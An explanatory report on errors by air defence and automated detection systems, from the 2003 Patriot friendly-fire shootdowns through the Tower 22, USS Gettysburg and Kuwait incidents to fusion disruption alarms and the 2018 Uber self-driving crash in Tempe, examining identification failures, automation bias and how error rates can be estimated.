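At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery misidentified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. The Tornado was beginning its descent to an air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Patriot crew saw the symbol for a missile coming straight at them, and their identification friend or foe (IFF) query got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence.

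The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry report, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found the classification criteria much too broad. They covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world rather than only those Iraq was known to have, and an aircraft descending to land could meet them. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

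Identification friend or foe (IFF) failed both on the aircraft and at the battery. Ground staff had tested the aircraft's encrypted Mode 4 before the engines started, but there is no firm evidence that it answered any queries during the flight. The most likely cause was a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit, so the crew had no reason to follow the procedure for aircraft without IFF. The battery could send Mode 4 queries but had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry thought that the missing codes made the accident more likely. But if the power failure disabled every mode, loading them would have made no difference.

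The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They therefore lacked the wider air picture that might have shown them a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. The inquiry suspected that the poor link had also made it hard to obtain the Mode 1 codes, in which case the missing equipment removed both safeguards. In a thesis on this accident, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, McCarthy (2013) criticises risk assessments for treating such failures as independent.

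US Central Command concluded that the crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry lists the rules and the training among the causes, which does not contradict that conclusion.

### The F-16

A day later, about 30 miles south of Najaf, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody, as Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* reports. According to a 2004 article in the AI Incident Database, the pilot mistook the radar for an enemy one, while people at the battery thought they were under Iraqi mortar fire.

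The pilot also made an identification error under time pressure, after a radar warning. He had some reason to act quickly, because Patriot radars had locked on to a number of allied aircraft, whose crews had to manoeuvre hard and call radar planes to get the lock broken, according to The National Interest's *Fact*. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* describes the battery as preparing to fire, but it is not publicly clear how the system classified the F-16 or whether the aircraft's IFF was working. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) claims that the crew had taken cover from mortars and left the radar and launcher on automatic, but nobody has confirmed this.

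### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. According to Hawley, they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. Only the launchers' standby status now prevented an automatic launch.

Just after midnight on 2 April 2003, Patriot screens showed a ballistic missile. Riggs (2004), a journalist who had been embedded with the unit, writes in *Blue On Blue* that the symbol looked more credible than earlier false tracks. Several batteries were tracking it, and the predicted point of impact was one of them, Echo Battery. With seconds left, the officer directing the engagement ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The system fired at once, before anyone had checked the track's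 speed, and hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, explains that Patriot radars working close together and following the same aircraft could produce "ghost tracks" of missiles that did not exist. If that happened here, the agreement between batteries did not confirm that the missile was real, because the batteries had jointly created the track. NORAD's faulty chip had shown different attacks to different command posts, which helped officers recognise the error, but Echo's crew had no such discrepancy to alert them.

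Accounts differ on what the system misclassified. Hawley believes that the crew fired at a ghost and that the interceptor's seeker, finding no missile, picked up the jet. According to the official summary, as reported in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, two batteries misidentified the jet itself. The difference matters for IFF because a working transponder can correct an aircraft's label, but a ghost, like a real missile, cannot answer a query. The public findings do not establish whether White's IFF was working. Riggs's sources say that headquarters saw another target marked "unknown", apparently the second F/A-18 in the pair, so IFF had probably not identified that jet.

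Investigators found that soldiers had violated launch procedures, and an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight, since the crew had done what the Army trained them to do.

Two other decisions went better. The second F/A-18 also changed to a missile on the screens of Alpha Battery, about 100 miles further south, which had orders to fire. Alpha had more time, and its officers examined the flight data and held fire. The next day, Echo's screens showed 15 missiles at once while the battery was out of contact with headquarters. Its officers had authority to fire but waited because they no longer trusted the system. Riggs had left the unit before these events and relies on unnamed sources. None of the battalion's data recorders was working.

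### Trained to trust the system

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary, identified three shortfalls behind the incidents. Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air defence systems shared too little information, which could leave a battery "very much alone". The Patriot also operated largely automatically, with crews trained to trust the software, which suited a heavy missile attack better than the war that took place. The panel asked for more operator control.

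Hawley had warned the Army about this in an unpublished 1992 paper. After the first Gulf War, he writes, the Army gave Patriot crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people. It drilled them in fixed procedures and judged them on whether they followed these, so they had little practice in deciding when the machine was wrong. The British inquiry likewise found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had learned to recognise threats in general, with little attention to false alarms. In laboratory studies, people rely more on an automated aid when they are hurried, and the Army was training its crews to do the same.

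A general summed up the operators' problem in an email as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts that training can fully solve it, because people are poor at watching a machine for long periods and then stepping in at the right moment. He concludes that a system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever its official mode.

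*Machine Failing* puts more of the blame on the way the Army buys software. Raytheon, the manufacturer, followed a development process in which soldiers tested the system only when it was nearly complete and too late to redesign. Riggs's reporting supports this. Crews in Kuwait saw false missile tracks before the invasion, and once a Raytheon employee burst into the operations centre shouting at them not to shoot. A battery in Jordan had encountered the same fault, but nobody told the units in Kuwait. Raytheon's training system could not reproduce the false tracks, so crews could not practise on them.

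Training would not have repaired the Tornado's IFF, but Alpha and Echo suggest that officers can stop a false engagement if they have a reason to doubt it and time to check. The Army has since added similar incidents to its training and taught crews how to question a classification. Hawley reports that crews in later tests still made the same kind of mistake when events did not follow the script.

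### What error rate can be claimed

The same few incidents give very different error rates, depending on what one divides them by:

| Measure | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Threatening ballistic missiles that Patriots did not engage | 0 of 9 | 0% |
| Engagements that hit friendly aircraft | 2 of 11 | 18% |
| Engagements that were friendly-fire incidents, including the F-16 | 3 of 12 | 25% |
| Aircraft shot down per coalition flight | 2 of 41,000 | 1 in 20,500 |
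| Aircraft shot down per possible sighting by a battery | 2 of about 2.5 million | Less than 1 in a million |

The first row comes from the Defense Science Board, which judged eight of the nine interceptions successful and the ninth probably so. Nine missiles are too few to establish a low miss rate. Patriots that failed to engage 28% of such missiles on average would still have a 5% chance of engaging all nine. Patriots also let at least six other Iraqi missiles pass because of where they were going to land, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, so these don't count as misses.

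Hawley puts the share of Patriot engagements that involved the wrong target at 18%. *Machine Failing* gives 25%, but that figure includes the F-16, which no Patriot fired at. Neither figure measures how dangerous it was to fly past a battery.

The number of flights is a better denominator for that, but still a poor one. Many of the 41,000 flights probably never came within range of a Patriot, and a pilot returning over several batteries ran a much higher risk than average. The estimate is also uncertain because there were only two losses, with a 95% interval from about one loss in 170,000 flights to one in 5,700. The last row makes the system look far safer than it was, because it assumes that each of some 60 batteries could have detected every flight.

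Even an error rate of one in 20,500 flights was too high for this war, because there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile that Patriots engaged. To keep the expected number of friendly aircraft shot down to 0.1, the system would have needed an error rate of no more than one in 410,000 flights.

A larger share of alerts than of engagements was false. Riggs reports hundreds of false missile tracks. If there were 300, and all 15 Iraqi missiles in the official count appeared on the screens, about 5% of missile alerts were real, compared with 82% of engagements. The 300 is only a guess at what "hundreds" means, and it includes tracks from before the invasion. Even so, crews and procedures must have kept nearly all the false alerts from leading to engagements.

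### The case for automatic fire

Despite his criticism, Hawley defends a high level of automation when many ballistic missiles arrive at once. Operators who insist on checking each track could be overwhelmed, and real missiles would get through. In 2003 the crews also had reason to fear chemical warheads. The Army said the first interception of the war protected 4,000 soldiers and 100 helicopters, and someone who accepts that estimate might consider the loss of two aircraft acceptable given that nine missiles were intercepted.

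After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriots from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that there is often too little time to get permission against a ballistic missile, so the order in effect took the Patriots out of the war. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so nobody found out how many would have got through under the rule.

Protecting the Tornado mostly did not require extra decision time, so the argument from speed is weak there. Narrower criteria for anti-radiation missiles, a cockpit warning for every IFF failure and return routes planned around the batteries would have left the crew their full minute to decide. The argument is stronger for the F/A-18. Echo Battery's screens showed a missile seconds from hitting the battery, and if the missile had been real, a crew that stopped to check might have died. The false track should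 have been addressed before the invasion, when soldiers in Jordan and Kuwait were already seeing others like it.

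## Air defence errors from 2024 to 2026

In December 2024, the captain of the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American jets. Sailors had repeatedly seen the ship's identification equipment fail, but the people on watch didn't know about it. Similarly, some soldiers had seen the Patriot's false missile tracks before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but nobody told the batteries that later fired. By 2024, air defenders also had to look out for attack drones, which are small, fly low, and can resemble both birds and the defenders' own drones. In January 2024, a crew at a base in Jordan failed to stop one.

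### Tower 22

On 28 January 2024, an attack drone hit the living quarters of Tower 22, a small American base in Jordan near the borders of Syria and Iraq, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 70. *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024) quoted two unnamed officials who thought the crew might have mistaken the attack drone for an American one returning at the same time. A week later, *Drone that killed U.S. troops in Jordan probably went undetected* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution) reported the military's first assessment, which was that the drone had flown too low to be detected.

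Army investigators later concluded that the radar had detected an unknown object and nobody had assessed it, according to a Washington Post account of their report republished in Stars and Stripes (2025). The Army withheld more than half of the report. Just after 4 a.m., the base learned that a social media channel linked to local militias had posted plans for a drone attack, and the second-in-command told the watch to "stay vigilant". At 5:30 the watch team was following the returning American drone. A minute later the unknown object appeared on the screen, approaching from the south, but the team and its surveillance camera were still following the friendly drone, and the explosion came at 5:35.

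The American drone therefore seems to have distracted the crew rather than caused them to misidentify the attacking drone. The crew told investigators that they never saw the attacking drone on their screens, only two objects that they took for birds or for something too far away to matter. If one of those objects was the drone, the detector picked it up and the crew dismissed it. The public part of the report doesn't establish whether it was.

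Either way, the object looked routine. The base's radars didn't classify what they detected, so they couldn't help the crew tell a drone from a bird. Tower 22 had also been quiet. Militias backed by Iran had attacked American troops in the region at least 168 times since mid-October, but an official told The Washington Post that 99% of the attacks were in Iraq and Syria, leaving one or two elsewhere. On most nights it was reasonable to think an attack unlikely, but it was less reasonable that night because a specific warning had come 90 minutes earlier.

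Tower 22 had no weapon that could shoot down a drone, because the regional command had refused a request for one, along with a request for a better radar. Apart from electronic jamming, the crew could only tell some 350 people to take cover, which would have done little harm if no attack came. If a needless alarm does a thousandth of the harm of a missing one, the alarm is worth sounding whenever the chance of an attack exceeds about one in 1,000. The cry-wolf effect limits how low the threshold can be, since soldiers woken for every flock of birds will soon be tired and ignore the alarm.

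Another minute of tracking would probably have shown an object flying steadily towards the base, making birds a less likely explanation, but the crew already had four minutes and were not looking. The square-root rule for observation time holds only if a person or system uses the extra readings. Investigators blamed exhaustion, poor drills and unclear authority. An enlisted leader was in charge of the night shift, and the crew "did not feel fully empowered to make important decisions". The Army has since cut the night shift from twelve hours to eight.

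The attackers may also have timed the strike to coincide with the landing. If so, they were exploiting the crew's distraction, and an error rate measured on ordinary nights would have understated the risk.

### USS Gettysburg on 21 and 22 December 2024

Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts in the Red Sea. The Houthis, who control much of Yemen, had tried to attack US Navy forces there more than 200 times since October 2023. In December 2025 the Navy released a heavily censored investigation of the night Gettysburg fired on the carrier's own jets.

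The timeline below combines reports from Air Force Times, The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, and The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). The count of real attackers comes from The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*. The times of the shots are in Greenwich time, three hours behind Yemen, and the earlier times appear to be in Greenwich time too.

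| Time, 21 December | Event |
|---|---|
| About 17:00 | American aircraft set out to strike Houthi targets in Yemen |
| About 18:00 to just after 21:00 | Link 16, the data network that ships and aircraft share, is down |
| During the night | The Houthis respond sooner than the crew expected; the carrier group shoots down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones; commanders switch some strike jets to defence |
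| As the jets return | Gettysburg's watch changes; a helicopter landing reduces the ship's radar coverage; its IFF malfunctions, as does the radar of an E-2D warning aircraft |
| 23:25 | Gettysburg fires at an F/A-18, whose crew eject; someone calls on the radio, "Stop shooting at us" |
| By 23:26 | Gettysburg fires at a second F/A-18 and misses |
| Until about 23:30 | The battle watch captain gives no order to hold or cease fire |

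The first jet was a tanker coming in to land. Its crew thought the missile was meant for a Houthi drone until the missile turned towards them. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. Gettysburg also tracked a third F/A-18 but did not fire on it.

The watch saw these aircraft as "unknown" contacts. After a night of real attacks, Gettysburg's crew assumed by default that an unknown contact was a cruise missile, whereas Stark's crew had assumed it was harmless. Gettysburg's crew also believed that every friendly aircraft had already landed, so they ruled out the main alternative. The ship had taken no part in planning the strikes, and its captain had been surprised to hear that strike jets were now flying defence.

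### What a silent aircraft proves

IFF and Link 16, over which aircraft broadcast their own position and identity, can both show that an aircraft is friendly. Neither can show that an aircraft is hostile, so a crew has to infer that from silence. How much silence proves depends on how often friendly aircraft are silent too:

likelihood ratio of silence = P(silent if hostile) / P(silent if friendly)

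A missile never answers, so the top line is 1. Suppose that each system, when it works properly, fails to identify 2% of friendly aircraft, and that one in 100 objects approaching the ship is hostile. If the two systems fail independently, these are the odds and probabilities after both have stayed silent:

| Condition of the two systems | Friendly aircraft silent on both | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a silent object is hostile |
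|---|---|---|---|
| Both work properly | 0.04% | 2,500 | 96% |
| IFF misses half of friendly aircraft | 1% | 100 | 50% |
| Both miss half of friendly aircraft | 25% | 4 | 4% |

The rates are invented, but they show why it matters whether a crew knows about a fault. When both systems are failing, a silent object is probably friendly, but a crew that doesn't know about the failures will be almost certain that it is hostile. Even if one in ten objects is hostile, as may happen during an attack, the chance that a silent object is hostile is only about 31% when both systems are failing.

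Gettysburg's crew had less reliable identification data than they knew. The War Zone quotes investigators on several intermittent IFF faults. The display showed old replies, failed to show replies in Mode 5 (an encrypted military mode), or didn't match replies to the ships' shared radar picture. Link 16 had also been deteriorating for weeks. According to The Washington Times (2025), the sailors who had just taken over the watch didn't know about the IFF malfunction. Investigators attributed the error partly to "expectation and false belief" that both systems were working.

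A fault on the ship can also make every friendly aircraft appear unidentified at once, whereas a fault on one aircraft, such as the British Tornado that a Patriot shot down in 2003, affects only that aircraft. A crew who see several unidentified contacts in a row may mistake them for a volley of missiles when the cause is a single broken system.

The reduced radar coverage, which lasted until shortly before Gettysburg fired, also left the crew with less of each aircraft's flight path to judge. The E-2D might have given them an independent view from above, but its radar was faulty.

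### Sensor faults, judgement and training

Investigators put most of the blame on people. They found that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that the decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). They also found that sailors across the carrier group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". The Washington Times mentions "multiple data points" that should have identified the jets as friendly. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s* reports that investigators faulted crew members for relying too much on the accuracy of information from the ship's technology. This reliance fits the definition of automation bias, the reverse of what happened on Vincennes.

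The crew had little training in questioning the display as a team. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the 45 days before the shooting with the carrier group, and a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists poor joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for colleagues stepping in when they see a mistake.

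Equipment faults contributed to the incident, although the summary doesn't mention equipment and The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed. The same article lists the failed IFF and radar among the reasons the jets appeared as unknown, and the Navy told reporters that it had spent more than $55 million since the incident correcting faults in the Aegis combat system. Investigators seem to have thought that a competent crew would have coped with the faults.

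Some evidence supports that view. A Navy official said that the IFF problem was "across the board", not confined to one cruiser, and that more than 30 warships had taken part in the fighting. If the fault alone had been enough to cause a shootdown, there might have been more of them. But other ships may not have faced the same combination of a broken IFF, a new watch and jets returning just after an attack, and their crews, even if competent, might well have been lucky too.

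The captain's decision time is less clear than the investigators' wording suggests. Fortune (2024) reported soon after the incident that earlier Houthi attacks had left sailors only seconds to decide. A cruise missile flying at 270 metres per second covers about 16 kilometres in a minute, but the public accounts don't give the range at which Gettysburg fired. So we can't work out how much risk waiting another minute would have added if the contact had been a missile.

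The radio call came in the same minute as the first shot. At about that time, the carrier group's legal adviser noticed that the supposed missile now carried the markings of a friendly aircraft. A captain who had waited 60 seconds would probably have had both pieces of evidence and seen the jet slowing down to land. The call could only have come because Gettysburg had already fired, but the markings did not depend on the shot.

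The second shot is harder to justify than the first because the warning had begun to spread by then. Calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored, and investigators concluded that the admiral in charge of the carrier group should have intervened. Intervening only required passing on what the pilots were saying, not identifying an unknown aircraft from radar data.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait at about 7 a.m. local time on 2 March (11:03 p.m. Eastern time on 1 March). In a statement reported in Newsbeast's *Από λάθος του Κουβέιτ η πτώση των αμερικανικών μαχητικών*, US Central Command confirmed that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely. The command called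 it an apparent friendly-fire incident and said it was investigating.

Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the pilot of a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fired three missiles and hit three US F-15Es. According to the report, Kuwaiti forces were on high alert as Iranian drones came in, and declared the F-15Es hostile when they appeared on radar. The Journal relied on three people familiar with the first findings, and Zougla's *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ* notes that Reuters could not verify the account. Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* cites similar claims made to Air & Space Forces Magazine. These accounts don't contradict Central Command, which did not specify whether the missiles came from the ground or the air.

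No investigation report appears to be public. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that the Congressional Research Service, which provides research to the US Congress, lists all three F-15Es as friendly-fire losses. This confirms that friendly fire destroyed them, but we don't know whether their IFF was working, whether Kuwaiti forces could query it, or whether a person or a machine first labelled them hostile. Without these facts, nobody can assign the error to a sensor, a data link or a pilot.

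If the Journal's account is correct, the contacts probably looked routine for that morning, since people on high alert were already watching hostile aircraft arrive. Another minute might have helped them identify the contacts by speed, because an F-15E can fly far faster than a propeller-driven drone. But speed was a less reliable clue because Iran was also attacking with crewed aircraft, according to Central Command, and with at least some jet-powered drones. Unlike a missile battery, a fighter pilot can fly closer and look. It was daylight, but nobody has published how far apart the aircraft were or whether the pilot had time to do this.

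### A miss in Kuwait 21 hours earlier

Defenders in Kuwait had made the opposite error the day before, when they missed a real attack. An Iranian drone struck an American command post at Port Shuaiba just before 10 a.m. on 1 March and killed six soldiers. The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026) describes the Army's report on the attack. Soldiers had been in bunkers since an alarm at seven. At about 9:38 the loudspeakers announced "all clear", and the soldiers took off their helmets and went back to work. No radar detected the drone and no alarm sounded before it struck.

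Unlike at Tower 22, there was no sensor reading for people to examine at the port in Kuwait. The soldiers' first warning was an unusual noise that lasted about ten seconds, according to KJLH's *Army investigation indicates air defenses failed in deadly Kuwait attack*. An extra minute would have helped only if it had brought the drone within view of a sensor. The "all clear" made matters worse because it presented a lack of detections as assurance of safety. A lack of detections is weak evidence of safety when the miss rate for drones is high, as it may have been at the port. WSOC-TV's *US soldiers' accounts contradict Army's finding that it made 'every effort'* reports that soldiers had asked for a specialised counter-drone system before the attack and been refused, and that the nearest Patriot was poorly suited to shooting down drones. Arab News' *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in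 Kuwait evaded US defenses* identifies the attacker as a jet-powered Shahed.

Nobody has published evidence that Sunday's deadly miss contributed to Monday's error by making defenders quicker to fire. The Kuwaiti forces had enough reason to be tense even without the miss.

### Why there is no error rate

No false-alarm rate or miss rate is public for the Red Sea campaign or the air defence of Jordan and Kuwait. Nobody has published how many harmless objects the defenders examined, or how many real attackers produced no timely alert. The Army's report on Port Shuaiba comes closest, describing "hundreds" of ballistic missiles and "thousands" of drones, of which "most" were intercepted. If there were 2,000 drones, "most" could mean that anywhere from a handful to almost 1,000 got through. Even an exact interception rate would measure the whole defence rather than detection alone, because a drone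 can get through after a correct and timely alert if nothing can shoot it down.

Public incidents can't supply the missing error rates, because an error becomes public only when it has a visible result. If a radar misses a drone that then crashes in the desert, there is no record of the miss. If a crew labels a friendly jet hostile and corrects the label 20 seconds later, the error will rarely make the news. Central Command's first statement on Gettysburg mentioned only the jet that was shot down. The near miss and the third jet appeared in the official findings a year later.

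There may also be fewer independent errors than the number of aircraft lost or shots fired suggests. Three F-15Es were lost over Kuwait, but if one pilot misidentified the formation, that was a single error. Gettysburg's two shots likewise resulted from the same faults and the same false belief. With a single such event, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number runs from about 0.025 to 5.6, a factor of more than 200. An error rate would be even more uncertain, because the number of flights must also be estimated.

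## Learned detectors that must answer within seconds

A learned detector gets its rule for identifying threats from examples, unlike the Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado in 2003, which compared each track with criteria that people had written. Engineers collect and label recordings of threats and non-threats, then run a training program that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels.

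The usual model is a neural network. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel or the latest readings from a set of sensors. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes the results through a simple curve to the next layer. The last layer produces a single sum, z, which the network converts into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

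If z is 0, the score is 0.5, and if z is 3, the score is 0.95. In training, the penalty is −log(score) for a real threat and −log(1 − score) for a non-threat, so it is largest for confident mistakes. In use, the detector raises an alert when the score is above the threshold.

A deadline limits how many camera frames or readings the network can use, which weakens the evidence, as in the square-root example. It also limits computation, so designers may need a smaller network or one that stops partway through its layers, which usually reduces accuracy somewhat. The scene may also change during the calculation, even a fast one.

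### Disruption alarms at JET

Researchers can measure both error rates well only if real events are common. Failures in fusion experiments are common, unlike missile attacks. The Joint European Torus (JET), near Oxford in the UK, was a tokamak, a machine that holds hot plasma in a ring with magnetic fields. In a failure called a disruption, the plasma suddenly collapses, which can damage the machine. A timely alarm can open a valve that floods the plasma with gas, but this ends the experiment, so a false alarm can stop an experiment that could have continued. The review *Disruption prediction with artificial intelligence techniques* notes that the warning signs can also appear in plasmas that never disrupt.

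Ferreira (2018), in *Applications of Deep Learning to Nuclear Fusion Research*, used 9,798 JET experiments, of which 17% ended in a disruption. Each network input covered one second of radiation measurements from 56 channels, in 200 time steps. One version of the network estimated the probability of a disruption, and another estimated the time left before it. The system raised an alarm when the probability was high enough and the estimated time short enough. An alarm less than 30 milliseconds before the disruption counted as a miss, because JET needed that long to respond.

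With thresholds of 0.85 for the probability and 1.5 seconds for the time, Ferreira reports 10.1% false alarms and 4.4% missed alarms in 980 experiments kept out of the training data. But these are shares of all experiments. Only 15.9% of the 980 ended in a disruption, so the network missed about 28% of disruptions. The table converts four of Ferreira's settings in the same way:

| Probability at least | Time left at most | False alarms, as a share of safe experiments | Misses, as a share of disruptions | Share of alarms that were real, leaving out late ones |
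|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.5 s | 3% | 72% | 62% |
| 0.90 | 1.0 s | 7% | 43% | 60% |
| 0.85 | 1.5 s | 12% | 28% | 53% |
| 0.80 | 2.0 s | 17% | 17% | 48% |

At its strictest setting, Ferreira's network caught only 28% of disruptions. APODIS, the predictor then in use at JET, had a reported success rate of 85.38%, with 2.46% false alarms. Ferreira thought the two were close, and the network did classify 85.8% of experiments correctly, but the follow-up paper *Deep Learning for Plasma Tomography and Disruption Prediction from Bolometer Data* (2019) gives APODIS's figure as the share of disruptions caught. The network did have the advantages of using a single type of sensor and warning earlier. Its successful alarms came 929 milliseconds ahead on average, compared with 350 for APODIS.

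In *Towards Transparent and Accurate Plasma State Monitoring at JET*, Bürli, Pau and colleagues (2025) compared a network that used only the current readings with one that used about a second of history. They tested both on parts of a set of 430 experiments. The network without history missed 2.4% of disruptions and gave false alarms in 55.7% of safe experiments, while the one with history missed 9.5% and gave false alarms in 23.3%. Using history raised d′ only from about 1.8 to 2.0, so much of the difference in error rates amounts to a higher alarm threshold.

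Adding a second trigger, a magnetic disturbance that often precedes a disruption, reduced the history network's misses to zero but left its false alarms at 23.3%. More than half of these false alarms came within 200 milliseconds of a real instability that did not end in a disruption. If such alarms don't count as false, the rate is 8.2%, and it falls to 6.1% when the score must stay high for 200 milliseconds before the alarm sounds. That wait would be too long for the fastest disruptions, which develop in less than 200 milliseconds, unless the second trigger caught them. The paper gives no minimum warning time like Ferreira's 30 milliseconds, so some of the disruptions counted as caught may have had alarms that came too late to use.

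*PHAD* reports even better results, the best for JET. It uses three models for different stages of the build-up to a disruption and reports close to 100% detection with a few percent of false alarms in almost 1,000 experiments. The last model gives its alarm only a few tens of milliseconds ahead, which leaves little margin if the machine needs 30 milliseconds of warning.

Faster computers would not remove most of these errors. The system in *A real-time disruption prediction and mitigation system for the EXL-50U spherical torus* (2026) goes from measurement to command in less than a millisecond, yet it detected only 82.4% of disruptions, with 16.5% false alarms.

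### Scoring accuracy and delay together

An ordinary test compares a detector's answer with the image it came from, no matter how long the answer took. Li and colleagues introduced a stricter test for self-driving cars, called streaming accuracy. As *Bend the Clock* (2026) explains, it compares the detector's latest available answer with the scene at the moment of scoring.

Small delays can matter a great deal in such a test. A common rule accepts a detection if the predicted box and the true box share at least half of the total area they cover. If an object of width w has moved sideways by a distance d since the camera recorded it, the shared part is

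overlap = (w − d) / (w + d)

which falls below half once d exceeds a third of w. A car 4.5 metres long that crosses the view at 15 metres per second moves that far in 0.1 seconds. A detector that recognised it correctly but answered later than that would then have made two errors, a false alarm where the car was and a miss where it is now.

Designers can compensate for the delay by training the network to predict where objects will be when its answer is ready. StreamYOLO did this for ordinary video, and *Bend the Clock* applies the idea to cameras that record changes in brightness instead of whole frames. *CorrDiff* (2025) describes another approach, Chanakya, which learns when to switch to a lower image resolution or a smaller model. In three-dimensional detection, a car can correct for its own movement, but according to *Towards Latency-Aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving*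 (2025), predicting how other objects will move remains difficult. A manoeuvring weapon would presumably be harder to predict than traffic.

Koshizuka and Yaguchi (2026), in *Horizon-Aware Early Event Prediction for Tokamak Disruption Alarms*, also scored predictors against a deadline. They used data from three other tokamaks and required an alarm at least 40 milliseconds before a disruption. If the only alarm came later, it counted as false and the disruption counted as missed. Their main measure, F1, combines the share of disruptions caught in time with the share of alarms that were useful, and has a maximum of 1. The best average scores were 0.31 on Alcator C-Mod, 0.38 on DIII-D and 0.78 on EAST.

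The scores behind those averages differed greatly between copies of the same design. Koshizuka and Yaguchi trained their best model for DIII-D three times from different random starting points, and the three copies scored 0.10, 0.44 and 0.61. Their ability to rank dangerous experiments above safe ones varied much less, so a large part of the difference came from the alarm threshold. Koshizuka and Yaguchi set the threshold to give false alarms in about 1% of safe experiments in a separate sample. For DIII-D that sample contained at most about 740 safe experiments, so the threshold depended on about seven false alarms.

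An early-exit network saves time by adding outputs partway through its layers and stopping at the first one with a decisive score, much as Wald's test stops when the evidence is strong enough. If 80% of inputs exit after 5 milliseconds and the rest take 20, the average is 8 milliseconds. But the hardest inputs still take 20, so if the deadline is 10 milliseconds, the system has to use an indecisive score from an earlier output for them. These inputs may well include attacks that look like ordinary traffic. Wald's theorem about the fewest readings doesn't apply here either, because later layers reprocess the same readings rather than adding new ones.

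### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018 a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator on board to take over in an emergency. The US transport safety board, the NTSB, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's log:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement and response |
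|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
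| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; a one-second block on braking begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; an alert sounds and the car plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | – | The operator takes the wheel at 39 mph |

The NTSB calculated that the car could have stopped in time if a driver had braked fully within 3.5 seconds of the sensors first detecting the woman. But whenever the classification changed, the system discarded the object's earlier positions. Those positions would have shown her moving steadily across the road. Without them, the system treated an unknown object as stationary and a vehicle or bicycle as following its lane. It also had no rule to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

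Uber had added the one-second block because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The block applied whenever the car needed to brake harder than 7 metres per second squared, or to increase its braking suddenly. During that second the system checked the hazard and the operator was supposed to take over, but no alert sounded. The operator was looking down at a phone streaming a television show. When the block ended, the system still did not brake hard, because its designers allowed hard braking only if it could prevent the collision altogether.

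The car was about 22 metres from the woman 1.2 seconds before impact. If the brakes had immediately reached a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, the impact speed would have been below 20 mph. Uber's limit on how quickly braking could increase would have kept it at about 35 mph, so removing the delay alone would have helped only a little.

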